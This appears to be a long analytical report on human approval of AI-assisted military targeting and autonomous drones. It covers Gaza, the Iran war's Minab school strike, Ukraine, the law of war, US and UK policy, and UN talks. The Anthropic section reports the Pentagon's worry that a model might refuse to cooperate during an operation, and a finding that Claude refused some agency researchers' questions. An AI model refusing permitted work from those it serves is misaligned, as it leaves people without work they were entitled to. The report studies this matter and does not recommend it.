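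To judge whether approval was too slow in an attack, investigators would need to know when the radar detected the weapon, when an officer saw the alert, when the officer approved the interception and when it became too late to intercept. If even an officer with nothing else to do would have had only a second or two, the attack left too little time for a human decision. If the officer took several minutes to respond because they were busy with other drones, the unit needed more officers or better software.

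### Lavender and the Gospel

An army that plans its own strikes decides how many to carry out and how many people will review them. Reviewers may still get almost no time, and the best-known claims of this concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Their investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

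The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. According to Outlook India's summary of the military's position, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

These accounts conflict over what the software did, but not necessarily over how long people took. The military describes who makes the decisions, and three people can each make one in 20 seconds. An officer might reasonably take 20 seconds to confirm the work of an analyst who had spent a day on the file, but a review that short would be almost worthless if nobody had examined the file before. The Cipher Brief article presents rubber-stamping in Gaza as already observed, but gives no review times that would settle the question.

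If the reported numbers are right, spending only 20 seconds on each name was a choice about staff and pace, and the volume of work did not require it. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed would take about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 20 people working ten hours a day could complete in about a month. Ten minutes might still be too little to establish whether someone is a militant, and some targets would have moved before the reviewers finished.

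If the computer recorded when each reviewer opened a file, which evidence they looked at and how often they rejected a name, an investigator could tell whether a quick confirmation came at the end of a longer review or was the whole review.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. AI helped them do this, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, identifies the software as the Maven Smart System, which the US Army had earlier tried out in exercises.

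A simple calculation shows why these numbers alarmed people. The average time available for each target is

(minutes available × number of cells working in parallel) / number of targets.

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 1.44 minutes per target. Ten cells working in parallel would have 14.4 minutes per target.

The calculation leaves out any work done before the war. Planners can examine a fixed target such as a headquarters months in advance, and on the day a commander may only have to confirm that nothing has changed. If ten cells had worked ten hours a day for the two weeks before the attack, they could have spent well over an hour on each target.

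| Arrangement | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One approver, during the first 24 hours | 1.44 minutes |
| Ten cells, during the first 24 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| Ten cells, ten hours a day for two weeks beforehand | 84 minutes |

The time needed for a decision can also differ greatly from the average. A radar in an empty desert might need two minutes and a building in a town might need a day. A target usually passes through several people, including analysts, lawyers and commanders, and the same 84 minutes might have to cover all of them. A force attacking at this pace therefore needs either many reviewers or a great deal of preparation, but we can't tell from the 1.44-minute figure how long anyone took to approve a strike in Iran.

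Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, though he gave no measured times. He also questioned whether striking so many targets so quickly brought the United States closer to winning, and thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

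The first day's attacks came quickly because officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg. Missile launchers can drive away after the first bombs fall, and commanders can leave their headquarters. The risk of such targets escaping is a weaker reason for attacking every building on the list that day, especially one whose use nobody had recently checked.

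The argument from surprise also weakens as a war goes on. The number of targets struck reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 414 a day after the first day. At that rate, ten cells would have had around 35 minutes for each target. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A force with fewer targets left can spend longer on each one.

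Software can also identify far more targets than anyone intends to strike. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment and other military assets a week, according to the Cipher Brief article. One person working day and night would have 50 seconds to review each, and 50 people on duty at all times would have 42 minutes. But Ukraine doesn't have the weapons to attack everything on such a list, so its officers can skip most entries and look closely at those they are about to strike. The number of attacks is therefore a better measure of their workload than the number of detections.

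### The school in Minab

On the first day, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children.

Within days, American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible for the strike, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant to delay the report's release until after the elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, so most of what is known about the findings comes from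 officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

They described a series of small failures. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and was separated from the base by walls. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven with the other potential targets, still classified as military, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

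Several other factors made the error harder to catch. The order for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

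The role of AI is less clear. The officials said some staff had relied on it too much and had expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. None of these accounts establishes that AI mistook the school for a military building, since people had classified it as one years before. The accounts also don't establish whether software or a person gave the site its place on the list for the first day.

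If the officials are right, some staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. The strike cell's analyst made a similar mistake when no flag appeared for children at the farm. Whether the staff showed automation bias depends on whether they had access to the newer images. If they did not, and Maven was never designed to give such a warning, the problem was that they misunderstood the system.

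More time would not necessarily have saved the school. The wrong classification had gone uncorrected for about nine years, and an approver who spent an hour reading the same old record would have learned nothing new. The approver needed a recent image and someone to compare it with the record. If that comparison takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Central Command's original team of ten could have done this in five ten-hour days, but the one person left would have needed 50 such days. Even the larger team might not have caught the error, because officials had decided not to involve it in planning.

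A computer could have done part of the check in much less time. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps. The school in Minab had its own website. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has found some anomalies. Used this way, AI leaves officers more time for doubtful cases.

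Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI that copies existing procedures can speed up these errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. On this view, the short deadline in Minab was dangerous mainly because it made it even less likely that anyone would challenge an old assumption.

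The full investigation could show how much the deadline mattered. The most useful evidence would be the date of the newest image anyone examined, how long each reviewer had the file open, and whether anyone asked for more time. If superiors refused a request for another day, commanders chose speed over checking. But if staff had hours to spare and never opened a recent image, slowing the war down would have achieved little without a change in procedure.

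### When the link to the drone breaks

Terminal guidance is meant to let a drone complete its attack after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. The pilot finds a vehicle in the drone's video and selects it. The software then tracks the vehicle and steers towards it, even if the pilot's screen goes blank. The pilot may have had plenty of time to identify the target, but can't stop the attack once the link is lost. Major Danylo Polozhukho, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told journalists that his unit's drones can guide themselves through the last metres in this way, but that the unit uses no drones that choose their own targets.

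How much control the pilot loses depends on when the link fails. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses contact 400 metres from a truck. Nobody can call off the attack for the last 20 seconds, and in that time someone could walk about 30 metres and reach the truck. The pilot has still decided to attack that particular truck, having seen it moments before. If the link fails ten minutes earlier, before the pilot has found a truck, terminal guidance has no target to follow. The force must then give up the attack or let software search for a target.

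Jamming therefore physically limits communication, but not how long a person can think before the link fails. Armed forces also have some choice about the link. Both sides in Ukraine fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect, although the cable adds weight and limits range.

Ukraine also wants autonomous drones because so many of its operators die. The Cipher Brief article reports that one brigade said it had lost up to 70% of its operators, killed or wounded, in a week of attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation, and front-line units are at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, wanted to remove drone operators from the battlefield altogether.

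This is a strong reason to move operators away from the front, but not by itself a reason to take them out of the decision. Fedorov's first goal was to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as a later aim. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places. But remote control depends on a working link, so heavy losses and heavy jamming together make a stronger case for autonomy than either does alone.

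### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported that Ukraine had gone further in a test two years earlier. Its source, Kokhanovskyy, whose company had supplied the technology, said a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which AI searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and could not recall the drones.

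The unit later sent drones with human pilots to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy described the result as a couple of soldiers and a truck. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes that there is no recording of the attacks and that he did not supervise the test. The conclusion that the test drones killed the soldiers rests on what the piloted drones found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. In August, Fedorov also spoke to the New York Times about autonomous drones killing Russian soldiers in 2024, though he may have been referring to the same test.

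Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that the unit had no alternative. The drones flew without a link by design, and pilots could evidently fly other drones over the same area soon afterwards. Ukraine also didn't adopt the method more widely. 24tv.ua attributes this to Ukrainian rules against letting AI make the final decision to strike. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic instead told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with a person in the loop. Neither explanation suggests that lack of time made human approval impossible.

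Such an attack would be difficult to reconstruct from the drones themselves. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video. The most important records are therefore those made before launch. They would show the boundaries of the search area, what the software was trained to attack, how long it could search, and why the unit expected to find no civilians. A record of jamming in the area and the results of any piloted flights that day would show whether the unit could have kept control.

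### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times investigated the attack, and others who reported its findings described the human role differently.

Reports differ on how much of the strike people controlled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks selected the exact point to strike. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the drone had cameras and a computer but apparently no antenna, which led Ukrainian air-defence commanders to conclude that it guided itself. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes it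 as fully autonomous. Russia has not publicly confirmed either account.

The accounts are compatible if "autonomous" refers only to the flight after launch, but they could lead to different classifications under American definitions. If an operator selected the petrol station as the target and the software only decided which part of it to hit, the drone might count as semi-autonomous. If the station only marked where the drone should start looking for propane tanks, the software selected the target and the weapon was autonomous.

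Neither account supports the claim that there was no time for a human decision. A petrol station doesn't move, so whoever sent the drone could have studied the station for as long as they wanted. Ukrainian officials detected no radio traffic from any of the about half a dozen drones in the group. If the drone was built without a radio link, jamming didn't cut one. The designers may have left it out because they expected jamming, or because radio signals help defenders find a drone.

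The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A pilot with a working video link might still have avoided the wall, or seen the people and turned away. But human control would have protected civilians only if the pilot wanted to protect them, and a pilot might equally have flown on and hit the propane tanks, as the people who sent the drone intended.

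Investigators have unusually good evidence in this case because the computers recovered from this attack and from other drones were not encrypted. They could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of object the drones were trained to attack. A stored route to the petrol station would confirm that people chose the place. Investigators would need the Russian unit's orders to explain why those people chose it and whether they considered who might be nearby.

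## What law and state policy require of the human

The law of war applied to the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia as it would have to a pilot. No treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack, but treaties do impose duties on attackers. Governments disagree about whether people can carry out those duties well before a weapon fires or must do so at the time.

### The attacker's duties

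The fullest statement of these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds all states.

| Duty | Articles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives |
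| Caution in doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house or school is not in military use |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precaution | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm; call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive |
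| Weapons review | 36 | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |
| Command responsibility | 86, 87 | Prevent breaches by subordinates, and act on those that occur |

An attacker who kills a civilian by mistake has not necessarily broken these rules. Much depends on the word "feasible" in Article 57, which governments generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The strike cell's analyst had footage of the irrigation pipes open on the other screen, so looking at it was feasible and the cell probably failed in its duty. If the second drone had never taken off, a lawyer would ask whether the cell could have sent it. It probably could have if the brigade had a spare drone and ten minutes, but it might not have been able to if the brigade was under mortar fire.

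Proportionality is harder to delegate to software because the Protocol gives no rule for weighing the lives in a farmhouse against the destruction of a mortar, and the military advantage of destroying the mortar can change with events such as ceasefire talks.

The rule about doubt complicates Santoro's proposal to fix a confidence threshold in advance. With a threshold of 83%, the system could fire at a van that has a 17% chance of being harmless. The Protocol gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether that is too much doubt.

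Article 36 leaves each state to review its own weapons and does not oblige it to publish the results. The article covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, but it is debatable whether that includes software that only recommends targets. If it does not, the strike cell's software could enter service without an Article 36 review, even though it strongly influences who is killed.

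Under Article 86, commanders are responsible for failing to take all feasible steps to stop a subordinate from breaking the law if they knew of the breach or had information from which they should have concluded it was happening. This applies only if a subordinate has committed a breach, which software cannot do. If a drone unforeseeably kills men who have surrendered, the article may apply to nobody, which would make the responsibility gap legal as well as ethical.

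Article 57 helps more, because it applies directly to anyone who plans or decides on an attack. If the commander learns after the farm strike that the software mistakes pipes for mortars, and uses it unchanged the next morning, the commander has neglected a feasible precaution, whatever the software did.

### Two readings of the same duties

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that people must make these judgments about each attack in its particular circumstances. They can do that only if they can foresee and limit what the weapon will do. In *Autonomous weapons*, a statement issued during treaty talks in November 2026, the ICRC urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, but it did not ask for a person to approve every shot. A News reports that the committee wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that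 are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

The United States agrees that the duties fall on people, not weapons, but holds that a commander can fulfil them before launch by choosing a suitable weapon and deciding where and when to use it. On this view, the law sets what the commander must achieve but does not require a human in every loop. American officials have added that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and so help armed forces comply with the law.

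The ICRC and the United States can both appeal to Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC can stress that planners and deciders are people, while the United States can stress that planning happens early. They disagree partly about what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but it does not limit how long an attack may last or how many targets it may include.

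Suppose the commander sends ten drones into the farming valley for an hour to hunt mortars. If the whole hour is one attack, the commander judged it once, at launch, but if each truck is a separate attack, nobody has judged whether to strike the fourth truck. Article 51 limits the first interpretation somewhat by forbidding a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as one. But scattered farms may not be concentrated enough for that rule to apply.

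| How the cell works | On the ICRC's reading | On the American reading |
|---|---|---|
| The commander has ten minutes and sees both drones' footage | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| The commander has eight seconds and a score, though the strike could wait | Probably unlawful, because nobody judges the circumstances | Probably unlawful, because more checking was feasible |
| Autonomous drones hunt mortar teams in the farming valley | Probably unlawful, because nobody can foresee whom they will hit | Depends on what testing and intelligence gave the commander reason to expect |
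| Autonomous drones attack radar transmitters for ten minutes in an area empty of people | Could be lawful | Probably lawful |

The readings differ clearly only in the third row, and even there the American reading limits what the commander may do. If tests have shown that the drones sometimes mistake pipes for mortars, lawyers could argue about whether to weigh these predictable mistakes as expected civilian harm, or whether using drones known to be unable to tell farmers from soldiers is itself indiscriminate, which would make the strikes unlawful however many mortars they destroyed.

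The second row matters more for a targeting cell that already has a human in the loop. Neither reading makes a commander's approval lawful just because a person gave it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and defines both terms. It requires developers to design both kinds so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it does not define "appropriate".

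Even officers have misread this standard. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive was revised in 2023, called him "simply wrong". The revision kept the standard and, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

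Those procedures still require developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for further input. Operators need controls they can understand and training in what the system can and cannot do.

An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before it enters service. A later version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. The same rules cover a weapon that an army can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a developer cannot avoid the review by promising to use only the semi-autonomous mode.

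Several categories of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and strike objects rather than people.

| What the strike cell does | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Software recommends trucks, and the commander decides | The software on its own falls outside the directive |
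| Software selects trucks and fires, while the commander watches | Senior review before development and before use |
| Software shoots down rockets aimed at the cell's base, while an officer watches | No senior review, but testing and legal review |

Article 36 does not bind the United States, but the directive requires a legal review of every weapon it covers. Lawyers are under pressure to complete such reviews quickly. According to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, they should generally review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough for a jammer that lawyers have seen before, but it would be enough for software whose errors vary from one district to the next only if someone had already tested it.

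Some evidence also suggests that staff do not always follow Pentagon policy on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than binding rules. But commanders can rely on earlier testing and monitoring to satisfy the law only if that work was done.

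### The April doctrine and the ordered revision

In a chapter on the future, the unpublished targeting manual of April 2026 predicts that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor. This prediction does not by itself authorise such a weapon, and the directive would still apply to anything that selected and attacked targets. NDTV quotes the manual's advice to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and its view that such reliance raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The manual calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Under the manual, commanders remain responsible for obeying the law whatever automated tool they use.

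On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that a hasty update would weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also asked how the new directive would guard against bad recommendations from decision-support systems, which the existing directive does not cover.

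Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the revision or what it changes. Vincent's December article on plans for a new autonomous warfare command, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), gave October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating but did not mention a new directive. This is weak evidence that none has been issued, since the article was about the command. Until a new text is public, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

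A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may be true in practice, but it is wrong about the directive on the usual meaning of "in the loop", because the text provides for weapons that attack without further human intervention. A revised directive could therefore keep the same standard but greatly change how often a person approves an attack, by making senior approval quicker to get.

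### Congress and "ultimate human responsibility"

Congress could settle part of this by law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual act that sets military policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a system, records of how it chose targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and, as NOTUS reports, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but it would not ban autonomous weapons.

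The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and in October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final bill's content as open, so it is too early to say whether the human-responsibility clauses will become law.

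The Senate draft takes substantial portions from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. But it requires supervision and the power to stop an attack only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design requirements apply only as far as practicable.

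The ten drones that reportedly attacked near Chasiv Yar were designed to have no link to their operators. A manufacturer of a similar American drone could argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate, and the clause would then excuse the feature that removed human control. Before the drone could be used, independent testers would still have to try to jam and deceive it, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing would then have to certify it. The director would have to certify it again after major software updates. Liang notes that the administration had proposed to cut the director's office budget by two-thirds.

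Kelly's bill applies more broadly than the directive in one respect, because its design rules cover any military "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons. They would therefore seem to include the strike cell's software. Operators would need enough information about the software's reasoning to oversee it, and the cell would have to keep records that let investigators review a strike. Officers would also have to take regular tests in identifying targets by hand. The bill would not prohibit defences against incoming threats as long as they operated with human supervision.

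### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American company that provided its AI model Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, has tried to impose a stricter rule by contract. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. NDTV reports that the company believes the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

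The American reading of the law matters to the dispute because, if autonomous weapons can be lawful, a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not exclude them. The Pentagon held that the supplier should not add its own limits. It worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. When negotiations failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government keep a company's products out of defence contracts. He made the formal determination on 3 March 2026, under two laws.

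Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case so far. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and held that this law, unlike the other, did not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had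 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it had criticised him.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is more critical. It points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

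On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it because it had reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

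The judges are deciding how far the Pentagon may go against a supplier it regards as a risk, and whoever wins, their ruling will not settle whether a person must approve an attack. If the designation stands, other companies will have less reason to insist on a human decision in their contracts, and any such requirement will have to come from Congress or the Pentagon.

### Britain

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I and so has a treaty duty to review new weapons, but its policy on human control is about as flexible as the American one. The Ministry of Defence adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" in its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and explained that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. An officer who restricts drones to one kind of target in one area is involved in the second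 sense, even if nobody approves the individual attacks.

Carns was therefore probably right that his exceptions could fit the existing wording, though they would be a large change from his normal rule. Knighton used the old phrase again in June, so the Financial Times report of May 2026 is evidence that officials were reconsidering how to apply the policy, not that they had replaced it.

### The UN weapons convention

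An international rule could narrow these differences, and talks on one take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. After more than ten years of discussion, a group of government experts produced a final report with "elements for an instrument" for a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) saw these elements as a possible basis for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

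Drafts that the experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners prefer. The final elements may be worded differently, but wording of this kind would allow both readings of the law, since "context-appropriate" could mean approving each strike in a farming valley and limiting the search area in a desert.

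The main dispute at the conference was over what to do with the elements.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | A legally binding instrument, complete by the end of 2026 |
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots | One year to negotiate a binding protocol |
| The ICRC | An immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument |
| 163 states, in a UN General Assembly committee resolution the month before | Negotiation of an instrument |

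In earlier years Russia, India and the United States argued that a new treaty was unnecessary or premature. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision that nearly all the others want. Human Rights Watch blamed years of stalemate on some states' use of this rule.

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters, including A News, that a binding instrument was "still open". She called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. States had never before agreed under this convention to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed that it will be binding.

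Even a strong protocol might not apply to the strike cell, because the experts' mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons and the cell's software leaves the decision to its commander. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it.

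## How to design the team so that the human decision counts

A strike isn't lawful just because somebody approved it, so an armed force has to give the people who review strikes the means to judge them. Engineers and psychologists have suggested many ways to do this, but most of the evidence comes from medicine and other civilian work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended countermeasures to automation bias without pooling evidence on whether they work.

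According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most countermeasures either push people to weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that getting people to check the evidence was the more promising approach. To see what such checking would require, suppose the strike cell now covers a larger sector and its software makes 300 proposals a day.

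### Judging before seeing the score

The cell could hide the software's score until the analyst has looked at the truck and recorded "mortar", "not a mortar" or "can't tell". The analyst then has an opinion to compare with the score, as the West Point cadets did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions such methods, known as cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

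Hiding the score also doesn't hide that the software picked this truck. An analyst who sees only flagged vehicles can guess that the software flagged the next one too. The cell could mix in vehicles that the software didn't flag. Reviewing thirty of these a day, at 20 minutes each, would take ten hours of analysts' time, but the cell would also begin to find out what the software misses.

### A source the software hasn't used

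Judging first doesn't help an analyst who has only the data that misled the software, which is why the second drone mattered at the farm. The analyst must also be able to check the drone's footage quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Those studies tested explanations, not extra sensors, but they suggest the footage should appear beside the proposal and start at the relevant minute.

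Collecting ten minutes of independent drone video for each of 300 proposals a day would take 50 flying hours. The cell could reduce the number of flights by sending the second drone only when a proposal depends on a single phone or camera, or when a strike would endanger a house. Even the most careful reviewer would then be unable to detect some errors in the other proposals.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

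A score of 0.94 may not mean there is a 94% chance that the truck is a mortar team. Devitt's chapter *Meaningful human command* (2023) gives the example of a ground robot that is 95% confident it sees an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits what the model has learned, so cardboard cut-outs of wheels could produce it too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes a similar problem in language models, which can't reliably estimate their own uncertainty. Displaying uncertainty therefore helps only if engineers have checked the scores against the truth in the district where the cell works. The analyst can use the score if 94 of every 100 trucks that receive it turn out to be valid targets, but if only 70 do, showing it is worse than showing no score.

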